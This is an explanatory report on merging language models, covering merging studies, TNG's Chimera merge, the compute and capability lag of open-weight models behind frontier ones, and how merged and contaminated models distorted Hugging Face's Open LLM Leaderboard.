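### Merging what other people have published

Wang and colleagues trained their main set of specialists using the same recipe, each on a separate subject. Models on Hugging Face, by contrast, overlap in subject, and their makers had different aims. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested merging under these conditions in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. They took four base models with three to eight billion weights, downloaded twelve public fine-tunes of each, and merged random groups of two to twelve. They ran 16 standard tests on the merged models.

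Only task arithmetic, the oldest method Hitit and colleagues tried, reliably beat both the base model and every fine-tune in the merge. Its average gain was generally below 1%. The largest gain on any single test, 13%, came when another method merged all twelve fine-tunes of the smallest Llama model. TIES produced models that scored about the same as the base, but the researchers had set it to add only a tenth of the averaged change. They chose that setting in preliminary tests, so larger values presumably did worse.

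These results don't contradict Sakana AI's, because its test required both Japanese and mathematics, and no parent model was good at both. Hitit and colleagues tested whether merging a random set of fine-tunes produces a better all-round model, and most of those fine-tunes had little that would improve the others for that purpose.

Some newer methods get more capability from the same parent models by keeping extra weights for each specialty and mixing them in according to the input. *Dynamic Model Merging Made Slim* (2026) tested one such method on four fine-tunes of a Llama model and four of a Qwen model. The method beat earlier ones of this type by an average of 1.8 points on Llama and 1.4 on Qwen, but the merged model needed twice the storage of an ordinary one.

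### Chimera, a merge with 671 billion weights

In 2025, the German company TNG Technology Consulting merged two much larger models, R1 and V3-0324, both from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. R1 works through problems at length before it answers, while V3-0324 answers more directly. Each model has 671 billion weights, most of them in small sub-networks called routed experts. Each layer that contains routed experts has 256 of them, and a router picks 8 for each token, so the model uses only 37 billion weights per token.

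*Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025) describes how TNG built the merged model DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera. TNG took the routed experts from R1 and everything else, including the routers, from V3-0324. A program copied or averaged the 91,991 blocks of weights one after another, with no training. TNG tested the results on two machines, one with eight Nvidia H100 chips and one with eight AMD MI325X chips. Holding the model in memory takes about 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight, far more than a typical home computer has.

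Chimera scored about as well as R1 on a mathematics competition and a test of conversation while using about 40% fewer tokens, so merging made it more efficient than R1 but not more capable. Every other mixture the team tried also worked, although some traits changed abruptly. The models generally didn't mark the end of their reasoning as R1 does until R1's share of the merged weights reached 50.4%.

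TNG, a consulting company, published Chimera on Hugging Face, and by late May 2025 one hosting service was processing nearly five billion tokens a day with it. TNG didn't have the means to pretrain a leading open-weight model, but it could produce a useful variant of one because DeepSeek had published two models with complementary strengths and the same base. DeepSeek released an updated R1 that May, before TNG's paper came out.

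### Predicting which merges will work

Merging would be much cheaper if a team could tell in advance which models to combine. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to predict this using a three-billion-weight Llama model. They found 824 questions that it answered wrongly and trained a separate adapter to correct each answer, using the relevant Wikipedia article. Of these adapters, 639 succeeded. They then repeatedly merged each successful adapter with random groups of others and counted how often the model still gave the right answer.

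Some facts survived almost every merge, while others rarely did. The best predictor was how close the base model already was to the right answer. A fact usually survived if the model had given the right answer nearly as much probability as the wrong one it chose. Similarly, among 81 adapters for whole tasks, those for tasks the base model already did fairly well lost the least in merging. The size of the weight changes predicted very little, except that the adapters that merged worst had unusually large changes.

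This fits Yu and colleagues' view that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. It is discouraging for a team that specialises in a language or a branch of medicine the base model hardly covers, because merging is most likely to destroy what that team has added. Rahamim and colleagues improved results on weak tasks by giving those tasks' adapters more weight in the average, with little or no harm to strong tasks.

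They also argue that how well a model merges depends on the model itself. Their most robust adapters kept their facts whichever partners they were merged with. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) objects that a single score for each model hides the effects of its partner and of the merging method. If partners do make a difference, a team has to test combinations and can't simply rank the candidates.

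Training a specialist model longer can make it merge less well with others. Crisostomi found that merging models after one pass through their training data could match or beat merging fully trained ones. Adding task vectors is exact for a single gradient step, and the first pass comes closest to that. Developers normally publish the version that performs best alone, which may not be the one that merges best.

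Most theories of merging are also based on models fine-tuned on example answers. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, causes fewer conflicts between merged models. DeepSeek trained R1 largely this way, so the smooth results with Chimera fit the argument, but one pair of parent models is weak evidence.

According to Crisostomi, no low-compute score yet predicts merging success across different kinds of model, so teams have to build a merge and test it. A better average can hide losses, so Crisostomi also counts the questions that at least one parent answered correctly and the merged model got wrong. MERGE³ lost some of these answers, but fewer than standard merges did in every language tested.

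### Merging or fine-tuning on the same budget

Wang and colleagues compared their merged models with a single model fine-tuned on all nine subjects together. The merged models performed almost as well, and merging them took negligible chip time. But that excludes the time needed to train the specialist models on the same kind of data. A team that trained all nine itself would use about as much chip time as it would to train the joint model, and the result would be no better.

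Merging clearly saves computation over training when the specialist models already exist, or when their makers can't share the data. Even then, searching for a good merge uses up much of the saving. MERGE³ took 21 hours with 100 questions per merge. In that time, an RTX 4090 running at 5 × 10¹³ operations per second could do about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, enough to train a seven-billion-weight model on roughly 90 million tokens, or 300,000 worked problems of 300 tokens each. Training only an adapter would keep memory use within the card's limits.

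Training problems need not be hard to get. Mencattini and colleagues translated their test questions with an open-weight translation model, and a team could translate English training problems in the same way. They compared MERGE³ models with the parent models and with other merges, but not with a model fine-tuned on translated problems. Without that comparison, it is unknown whether a day of searching for a merge produces a better model than a day of fine-tuning.

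Klagges and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning a model with a penalty for long answers shortened its reasoning more effectively than merging did. Other researchers who merged models of 14 and 32 billion weights had trouble shortening answers without harming reasoning, so Chimera's success may not carry over to other pairs of models.

### Where merging is most useful

Crisostomi rates six uses of merging and related methods in the thesis:

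| Use | How applicable it is now | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Combining specialist models | High for open-weight and specialised models, lower for frontier models | Interference, lost specialist skill, the need for a shared base |
| Evolutionary merging | High for combining open-weight language models, medium for commercial products | Cost of testing, overfitting to benchmarks, safety testing |
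| Storing many specialists compactly | High for anyone who keeps many | Preserving each one's accuracy, especially in very large models |
| Moving a fine-tune to a new release of its base | Medium to high | Changed designs and vocabularies, results below fresh fine-tuning |
| Training across many devices without pooling their data | Medium | Aligning transformers, communication costs, privacy |
| Drawing varied models from a merge and averaging their answers | Medium to low | Little testing on large models, the cost of running several |

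Merging gets a lower rating for frontier models because of how developers make them. The classic merge combines models that are each expert in one task, but developers train a frontier model as a generalist, on broad mixtures of data and on people's preferences, so there is no separate mathematics or translation expert to merge. Crisostomi thinks merging is still useful for combining variants of a general model, such as one tuned for reasoning and another for following instructions. TNG's Chimera is a merge of this kind.

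## Does merging close the gap with the large developers?

TNG could not have pretrained a model like DeepSeek's, and Sakana AI lacked the data to train on everything its parent models had seen. Merging gave each a model it could not easily have made another way. But merging can close the gap with large developers only if it helps small teams more than it helps those developers.

The gap looks much larger in computing power than in capability. A frontier training run uses thousands of times more computation than a university group can perform in a year, yet the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. Because large companies make those open-weight models too, the short lag measures how soon small teams get access to capable models and is weak evidence about what they can build.

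### Computing power

Researchers noticed the gap before ChatGPT existed. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) studied papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology companies and elite universities had increased their presence in AI research since deep learning took off in 2012. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that purely academic teams had become less common in the fields that need the most computation, especially in work on large general-purpose models.

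Universities can still pretrain small models. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) showed that four data-centre chips could reproduce the one-billion-weight version of Pythia in 18 days. Pythia's developers had used 64 chips for three days.

The table compares larger training runs, using estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. The last column shows how long each run would take a university group with eight data-centre chips, each performing 10¹⁴ operations per second, the rate assumed earlier for fine-tuning.

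| Model | Weights | Operations to train | Time on eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 7-billion-weight model, 2 trillion tokens | – | 8.4 × 10²² | 3 years |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | Open | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 130 years |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 230 years |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 2,600 years |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 20,000 years |

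Epoch AI labels the figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. Newer chips are several times faster than those assumed in the table, but even with them the group would need centuries to match GPT-5's training compute.

These figures also leave out experiments, which take up most of the computing budget at AI companies, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese open-weight developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI calls companies like these two "compute-poor", but they still have far more to spend than a university department.

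The gap is widening for teams whose budgets aren't growing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Of the capacity added since 2022, 72% went to the United States and about 10% to China.

More computation doesn't reliably produce a proportionally better model. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 and Grok 4 scored 147.4. Grok 4 came out half a year earlier and used roughly 86 times as much computation, though Epoch AI suspects Grok 4 was inefficient for its size.

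### Capability

Most estimates of the capability gap, like Raschka's, count the time since a closed model first scored as well as the best open-weight model does now. From January to May 2026 the lag on Epoch AI's index averaged four months. That average counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. It rises to six months if the open-weight model must score higher.

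The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. Other major releases were further behind at launch, including DeepSeek's R1 at 130 days and Amazon's Ergo at 175.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking, partly to learn how long defenders have before today's best attack skills become available to anyone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier.

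AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks. The main one had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Its overall estimate of the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

Later results suggest that the cyber gap hasn't kept shrinking. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier on a different set of tests. AISI had warned that its July estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps two closed models had made that April. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a joint British and American evaluation, the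 leading US models produced complete working exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 produced none.

Public benchmarks probably make open-weight models look closer to the leading models than they are, because developers can tune a model to do well on questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten where they were private. That comparison uses only about 110 scores, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found a longer lag using nine tests, two of which had unpublished questions. It put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind leading US models, according to *Caisi states open models lag behind the American frontier*.

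The gap can also look wider in everyday work. Epoch AI tested six models on eleven tasks from its staff's jobs, including graphic design and data analysis. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, while the open-weight models struggled even with those.

Researchers disagree about the trend partly because they measure different things. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each. It took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the current era of agents. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. But closed models keep improving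 in the meantime, so open-weight models can match the first model of each era sooner and still be as far behind the newest one, or further. Epoch AI's index, which tracks the lag behind the newest closed models, shows a slight increase, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026.

### One gaming card

The best open-weight models are too large for most small teams to run themselves. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated the lag at 6 to 12 months for models that fit on a single top-of-the-range gaming card, an Nvidia RTX 5090 costing under $2,500.

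The lag varied by measure, from 6.3 months on a general index to a little over seven on two tests of knowledge and reasoning and 12.4 on LMArena, where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer than on the tests. The LMArena result fits that warning, although a model's popularity with voters isn't the same as its competence.

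A model needs memory for the text it is working on as well as for its weights. Epoch AI assumed that the model would handle about 8,000 tokens at once, but models that reason at length can produce 20,000 tokens in one answer. Epoch AI's memory figures imply that handling 20,000 tokens would reduce the largest model the card can hold from about 40 billion weights to 25 billion.

Small models have improved a great deal since then. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the best model a MacBook Pro could run went from 10 to 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index in 24 months. The leading models improved too. Mozilla found that in September 2026, the best model that fitted on one graphics processor was still 23 points below the leader on that index, and the best that fitted on one server was 10 points below.

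In *Are local LLMs worth it?*, Hegghammer (2026), an academic, describes spending £1,500 on two used gaming cards in 2024 to analyse jihadist propaganda without sending it to a company. By October 2026 the cards could run a 27-billion-weight model that was better than any ChatGPT model from before 2025 and could handle perhaps 70% of the tasks Hegghammer gives to AI agents. Hegghammer still calls the effort "a bit of a failure", because the larger models running in data centres always stayed far ahead. Hegghammer now does almost everything with an open-weight model hosted in a data centre, which costs far less than the leading closed models and, in this case, did more to narrow the gap than home hardware did.

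### Models that companies keep private

All these lags start from the day a closed model became public, or at least available for testing, but its developer had it earlier. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 was released 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. They also estimate that Fable was released 114 days after Anthropic finished training Mythos, if that training ended in mid-February 2026.

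If Anthropic had a model at Kimi K3.1 Pro's level 114 days before releasing one, the real lag on 3 December would have been about seven months instead of three. Seven months is probably too high, since Moonshot AI must also have had its model for some time before publishing it, and an update such as Fable 5.1 may need less preparation than an entirely new model. Some models never become public. Epoch AI says one reason its four-month estimate may be too low is that companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons.

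Private models matter more because they help a company build its next model than because only the company can access them. The company can use an unreleased model to write code, generate training data and run experiments. Outsiders cannot query the model to distil it, and they do not have the weights they would need to merge it.

### What keeps the lag short

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI asks whether each factor that might explain how smaller developers keep up helps them more than it helps the leaders. If both groups become twice as efficient, a tenfold gap in computing power between them stays the same.

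By that test, new ideas don't give smaller companies an advantage. These companies have talented researchers and good reasons to economise, but finding out whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of computation. Copying other people's ideas helps them more. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. But the leaders can copy too, most easily from developers who publish their weights.

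Epoch AI thinks distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is the most plausible way for smaller companies to gain ground. It guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several without closing it. About four billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what pretraining uses, were enough to pass on much of R1's skill to smaller models.

Comparing models of roughly the same size shows how new releases and distillation each contribute. The scores below are from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and come from the data behind Epoch AI's gaming-card estimate.

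| Model | Released | What its makers did | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | September 2024 | Pretrained a new base and fine-tuned it | 47% |
| s1-32B | January 2025 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on 1,000 examples from a stronger model | 60% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | January 2025 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on answers from R1 | 62% |
| Qwen3 32B | April 2025 | Pretrained a new base and trained it to reason | 67% |
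| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | Pretrained a new base and trained it to reason | 74% |

Distillation added 13 to 15 points to Qwen2.5's score within months of its release. A team led by Stanford University obtained most of that gain with its s1 model, but it still needed Alibaba's base model and answers from another company's model. New base models, along with their developers' own training, then raised the score to 74%, one point below what OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months earlier. The effects of distillation and new base models overlap, because developers often train new models partly on text that other models wrote.

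Quantization lets a graphics card hold a larger model, though it doesn't make the model itself more capable. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, an RTX 5090 has about 21 gibibytes left for weights, enough for 11 billion weights at 16 bits each or 40 billion at about four bits each. Among the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, the 7-billion-weight version scored 49% on GPQA Diamond and the 32-billion-weight version scored 62%, so quantization might give the owner of this card a gain of up to 13 points. The gain is smaller if compression makes the larger model less accurate.

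Epoch AI's essay doesn't discuss merging, and none of the lag estimates separates its effect from the others. As a rough comparison, the best score among 32-billion-weight models in the table rose by 27 points in ten months, or almost three points a month. When Hitit and colleagues merged random groups of public fine-tunes, the best method gained less than 1% on average, about as much as new releases gained in a week and a half. The two figures come from different tests, and small models improved unusually fast in that period because developers were teaching them to reason. But even at a third of that pace, new releases would match the gain from a typical merge in about a month.

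Merging probably explains little of why open-weight models trail the large developers' models by months rather than years. The exceptions are narrow tasks such as Japanese mathematics, where Sakana AI gained 22 points by merging models to get a combination of skills that no single parent had. A general-purpose release may not offer that combination for a long time, and may never do so for languages with few speakers.

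### How large developers use merging

Large developers merge models at nearly every stage of production. During pretraining, they regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Each training step uses only a small sample of the text, so the weights jitter around a good setting instead of settling on it. Developers usually remove the jitter by gradually shrinking the steps towards the end of the run, a phase called annealing. Averaging several recent checkpoints has a similar effect because much of the jitter cancels out.

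ByteDance's *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) tested averaging checkpoints during pre-training, on models with millions to over 100 billion weights. The averaged checkpoints performed better than the individual ones and closely predicted how the model would perform after annealing. A developer can therefore check how a run is going without running the annealing phase each time. Outsiders can't average the checkpoints of most published models, because the developers release only the final weights.

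Other developers average model weights at the end of pretraining. For Llama 3, Meta averaged checkpoints from the annealing phase to produce the published base model. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, repeated the last stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 several times, each with the data in a different order, then averaged the resulting weights.

Meta averaged models again during fine-tuning, combining versions of Llama 3 that it had trained with different data or settings. Google did much the same for Gemma 2. Both companies were making much larger-scale versions of what Wortsman and colleagues called model soups.

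Cohere, a Canadian company, used merging to divide the work among teams. Its report on Command A (2025), a model with 111 billion weights, describes how separate teams trained expert versions for areas such as code, mathematics and languages. Cohere merged the experts, trained new experts from the result using reinforcement learning, merged those, and then trained the merged model further. The teams could work in parallel, and one team could change its data without making the others start again.

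Anyone who downloads Llama 3, Gemma 2 or OLMo 2 gets the benefit of this averaging for free. A small team that merges derivatives of these models therefore starts from a model that already has some of the gains from merging.

### Who gains more

Wortsman and colleagues had 72 fine-tunes of the same base model, all trained for the same task. If they had published only the best one, as developers usually do, nobody else could have made the merged model that beat it. A large developer has many more unreleased models, because it spends most of its computing budget on experiments. Many are too small or too different in design to merge with the final model, but only the developer can use the rest.

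The suitability of a large developer's models probably matters more than their number, because the benefit of adding specialists falls off after the first five or six. A large developer can train matching specialists for merging, as Wang and colleagues did, while an outsider relies on public uploads, from which Hitit and colleagues gained very little. The difference between their results suggests that the developer has an advantage, but it doesn't show how large that advantage is, because the two experiments used different models and measures.

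A large developer can also design its specialist models for merging. Crisostomi found that models sometimes merge better after a single pass through their training data, and a developer can stop training at that point. It can train the merged model further to recover what was lost, as Cohere did. It can also test thousands of candidate merges in parallel, whereas Sakana AI's search would have taken two months on a home graphics card.

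The opposing argument is that outsiders gain more relative to what they had. A company that owns all the training data can usually train one model on everything, so merging mostly saves it time and coordination. Sakana AI did not have that choice because it lacked the training data for the models it merged. Without merging, a team in this position may not be able to improve its models at all.

Merging can improve a small team's model proportionally more than a large developer's while the gap between them grows. Suppose merging raises the small team's model from 20% to 25% on some test and the large developer's from 80% to 88%. The small team's score has risen by a quarter and the large developer's by a tenth, but the gap has grown from 60 percentage points to 63. That gap may not matter to a team that needs a model good enough to mark Japanese homework, but it will matter to a team trying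 to compete with the large developer or study the newest capabilities independently.

Small teams can merge public fine-tunes that the makers of closed models cannot merge into their own, because ordinary merging needs a shared base. OpenAI, for example, can't merge a public fine-tune of Qwen into GPT. It could only study the fine-tune's methods or train on its answers. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, can download any public derivative of its own base, test it alongside its private checkpoints, and merge the useful ones into its next release if their licences allow. Among large developers, those that publish popular bases are therefore the best placed to gain from the public's merges and fine-tunes.

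## What did merged models do to the open leaderboards?

From 2023 to March 2025, anyone who published an open-weight language model could enter it in the Open LLM Leaderboard, where it competed with models from Meta, Alibaba and other large developers. Hugging Face ran the tests for free. Hobbyists could make merges much faster than anyone could train models, and hundreds of small merges eventually ranked above much larger models. Many of these merges did better on the tests than in actual use, and Hugging Face began to hide merges by default.

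### What the leaderboard tested

Hugging Face's researchers built the leaderboard after struggling to reproduce other developers' results. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, papers and press releases often reported scores without the code used to produce them, or scores obtained with whichever prompts suited the model best. On the leaderboard, every model answered the same questions in the same order.

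The first version averaged six tests: ARC (school science), HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage), MMLU (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and GSM8K (school mathematics). All the questions were public. By June 2024 the best models matched people on ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, and some fine-tuning datasets included questions from GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Hugging Face replaced all six tests that month:

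| New test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer knowledge questions with ten choices instead of four |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions |
| MuSR | Solve long puzzles, such as murder mysteries |
| MATH, level 5 | Solve the hardest problems from school mathematics competitions |
| IFEval | Follow exact instructions, such as including a given keyword |
| BBH | Solve 23 kinds of difficult problem, many of them about reasoning |

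Hugging Face also stopped giving credit for lucky guesses:

normalised score = 100 × (raw score − chance score) / (100 − chance score)

A model that guesses on MMLU-Pro gets about 10% right, so a raw score of 55% becomes 50.

Some models moved by as many as 59 places, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*. The new top ten contained no hobbyists' merges, but this is weak evidence about merging because Hugging Face hand-picked the first models it tested. Users then voted on which models it should test next. Under the old system, Hugging Face had tested models in the order they were submitted, and some people had submitted many variants at once.

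The new scores also contained errors. In February 2025 Hugging Face re-evaluated 3,751 submissions because its software had rejected correct mathematics answers over their formatting. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that some models moved more than 200 places. The following month burtenshaw, a Hugging Face employee, announced that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead". It had ranked more than 11,000 models, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals*.

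### How many entries were merges

Crisostomi writes in a thesis dated May 2026 that roughly 30% of the models on the leaderboard are merges "at the time of writing". The leaderboard had closed fourteen months earlier, so the figure can only describe its archive. It probably comes from the MERGE³ paper (Mencattini et al., February 2025), which Crisostomi co-wrote. A footnote in that paper gives "around 30%", also "at the time of writing". Neither work gives a source or a count for the figure.

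A Korean counterpart had almost no merges. *Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard* (2024) reports that they made up 0.64% of 772 submissions, or about five models, and attributes this to restraint in the community. The true number may be higher, because 481 submissions had problems with their model cards, the pages where makers normally describe how they built a model. Even so, the difference is too large for 30% to be a general measure of how popular merging is.

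Merged models' share of entries also doesn't measure how much people used them. Entering a model was free, and one recipe with slightly different settings could produce dozens of entries. By June 2024 Hugging Face had tested more than 7,500 models and found that many of them had few users. The most used were generally new base models.

### The dispute over hiding merges

People who trained models were the first to object. In *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models*, the developer ajibawa-2023 complained that people worked to fine-tune a model, and then someone merged it with others and took the top places. Other users replied that a merge could be better than its parents, and that many models were hard to classify because their makers had fine-tuned them after merging. Phil337, a frequent tester, described contributors who released new versions within days of each other to gain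 a fraction of a point.

Clémentine Fourrier, who maintained the leaderboard, decided against a separate ranking for merges because some were of high quality. Hugging Face introduced a "merge" tag instead. Its staff tagged many models themselves but had to "rely on user good faith" for the rest. They later hid tagged merges from the default view, along with "moerges", which combine several existing models as the experts of one larger model. Fourrier noted in *Merge tags for MoE models* that hiding them worked only if a model's metadata was correct.

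Hiding models tagged as merges gave makers a reason to leave the tag off, because a declared merge lost most of its audience. In *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, fblgit reported several untagged merges in the top 50, including a 32-billion-parameter derivative of Qwen. Fourrier agreed to flag any that users reported.

Model makers who tagged their merges felt punished for it. gate369 wrote in *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults* that their merges had reached first place several times, but most visitors never saw them. The default settings grouped merges with deleted models and models flagged for breaking the rules, which made merging look disreputable.

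Fourrier replied that the real problem was tracing what a model was made from. Someone who fine-tunes Llama knows the base model and what is in the fine-tuning data. But the leaderboard now had "merges of merges of merges of deleted models", and nobody could tell what data had gone into them. Their makers could easily contaminate them by accident. Fourrier said that after a few rounds of merging and fine-tuning, good test results often failed to carry over to actual use. Phil337 had the same impression, and estimated that one fine-tune scoring 66.7 worked about as well as merges scoring 76.

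### How contamination passes through a merge

A merged model can inherit answers to test questions that its maker has never seen:

1. Someone fine-tunes a model on data that includes test questions, perhaps without knowing it.
2. The model memorises some of the answers, which become part of its task vector.
3. Its score rises, so people looking for good models to merge choose it.
4. Each merge passes on part of the task vector, including some of the memorised answers.
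5. The merged models also score well, so people merge them again.

Averaging dilutes the memorised answers, but it can dilute everything else even more. Suppose C is the task vector of a contaminated model, and X and Y are the task vectors of two clean ones. Two hobbyists each average the contaminated model with one of the clean models:

first merge = B + C/2 + X/2

second merge = B + C/2 + Y/2

A third hobbyist then averages the two merges:

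third merge = B + C/2 + X/4 + Y/4

The contaminated model now counts for twice as much as either clean model, although the third hobbyist may never have heard of it. Half of that model's task vector may preserve many of the answers. Rahamim and colleagues found that a fact usually survives merging if the base model was already close to getting it right.

The best-documented case began with a model called Marcoroni-7B-v3. It was a fine-tune of a merge, and one ancestor of that merge had a sister model that Hugging Face had flagged for contamination. A user called rishiraj traced what happened next in *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, and other users filled in the family tree:

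Marcoroni-7B-v3 → Marcoro14-7B-slerp → distilabeled-Marcoro14-7B-slerp → Beagle14-7B → NeuralBeagle14-7B

By then Marcoroni-7B-v3 was no longer on Hugging Face, but many of its descendants were still on the leaderboard. Nobody in the discussion proved that it had been trained on test questions. The case against it rested on its ancestry, its deletion and earlier suspicions about its GSM8K score.

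Maxime Labonne, who made several of these models and wrote popular tutorials on merging, accepted the charge. "I'm embarrassed I inadvertently spread contaminated models," Labonne wrote, and started again from other parent models. But Labonne thought the suspect merges performed better than uncontaminated models. Fourrier called the affair "a problem of metadata", because Hugging Face had no good way to make people declare a model's parents or training data.

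The same family appears in the research literature. Yu and colleagues demonstrated DARE by merging NeuralBeagle14-7B with Turdus, and reported results on the leaderboard's six tests. Both parents descend from Beagle14-7B, so anything Beagle14-7B had memorised could have reached the merged model through both of them, as in the formula above.

Stronger evidence of inflated scores comes from *ConStat* (2024), which checked whether models did better on well-known tests than their results on comparable questions would predict. It found that the three highest-ranked models with seven billion weights all had scores inflated by more than 10% on GSM8K, HellaSwag and ARC. Memorised answers may not be the only cause. The leaderboard had thousands of entries and, as *ConStat* points out, people often choose merge settings by benchmark score, so a merge can have an inflated score even if none of its parent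 models memorised the answers.

Contamination distorts a ranking only if some models have more of it than others. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared 47 public models' scores on original test questions and on paraphrases of them. No model's rank changed by more than three places. But most of these models were developers' own releases, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, rather than community merges. When Xiao and Cheng added models that researchers had deliberately trained on GSM8K's test questions, two of them fell 10 and 17 places on the paraphrases. The Open LLM Leaderboard may therefore have ranked developers' releases in roughly the right order while placing contaminated families of merges far too high.

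### RYS-XLarge

In 2024 David Noel Ng took first place on the new version of the leaderboard without training a model or averaging any weights. Ng (2026), in *LLM Neuroanatomy*, says the idea came partly from the stacked model Goliath-120b, which worked even though some of its layers received the output of layers that normally come after them. Ng wondered whether a single model would improve if it ran some of its layers twice.

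Ng tried this on Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, which has 80 layers. There are 3,240 ways to pick a block of consecutive layers to repeat. Running all six leaderboard tests on one version would have taken days, so Ng used two short tests with 16 questions each. One asked for answers to very hard arithmetic problems without any working, and the other asked how strongly a person in a given situation would feel various emotions. Two RTX 4090 gaming cards could run the model once Ng had quantized it. The best version repeated seven layers, numbered 45 to 51 (counting from 0):

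0 → 1 → … → 51 → 45 → 46 → … → 79

This enlarged the model from 72 to 78 billion weights. Ng made the same change to a fine-tune of Qwen2-72B by the developer MaziyarPanahi and submitted the result as RYS-XLarge, where RYS stands for "Repeat Your Self".

Ng reports gains of 17.72% on MuSR and 8.16% on MATH. These are relative gains, as the reported average shows, and the gains in points are much smaller:

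| Test | Before (implied by Ng's percentages) | RYS-XLarge | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.63 | 79.96 | −1.67 |
| BBH | 57.33 | 58.77 | +1.44 |
| MATH, level 5 | 36.03 | 38.97 | +2.94 |
| GPQA | 17.45 | 17.90 | +0.45 |
| MuSR | 20.15 | 23.72 | +3.57 |
| MMLU-Pro | 49.05 | 49.20 | +0.15 |
| Average | 43.61 | 44.75 | +1.14 |

The gain is small but more believable than a typical merge's. Ng never used the leaderboard's tests to choose which layers to repeat, so the search couldn't have overfitted to them. Contamination is also an unlikely explanation, because repeating layers adds no new information. Ng improved one of the best open-weight models with equipment a hobbyist could own, though Ng also thanks a German institute for time on H100 chips that helped scale the experiments.

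Most of the score, however, came from Alibaba's pretraining. Alibaba's chat version of Qwen2-72B had led the new leaderboard at launch with 43.02, less than two points below RYS-XLarge's score. The leaderboard also left out closed models and some of the strongest open-weight ones. In *Are no models being evaluated due to the lighteval/MATH-Hard dataset being unavailable?* (January 2025), T145 asked why DeepSeek-V3 was missing, and Hugging Face replied that tests were slow because its computing cluster was full. First place therefore did not show that a small team had caught up with the frontier.

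Other developers fine-tuned RYS-XLarge further. Its descendants held the top four places in the archived ranking in early 2026, with averages of 50.77 to 52.08. Some of this increase may come from the rescoring of February 2025. The contribution of the repeated layers is also unclear, because measuring it would require applying the same fine-tuning to a model without them. Ng eventually lost interest in the leaderboard after concluding that some entrants were training on its test questions.

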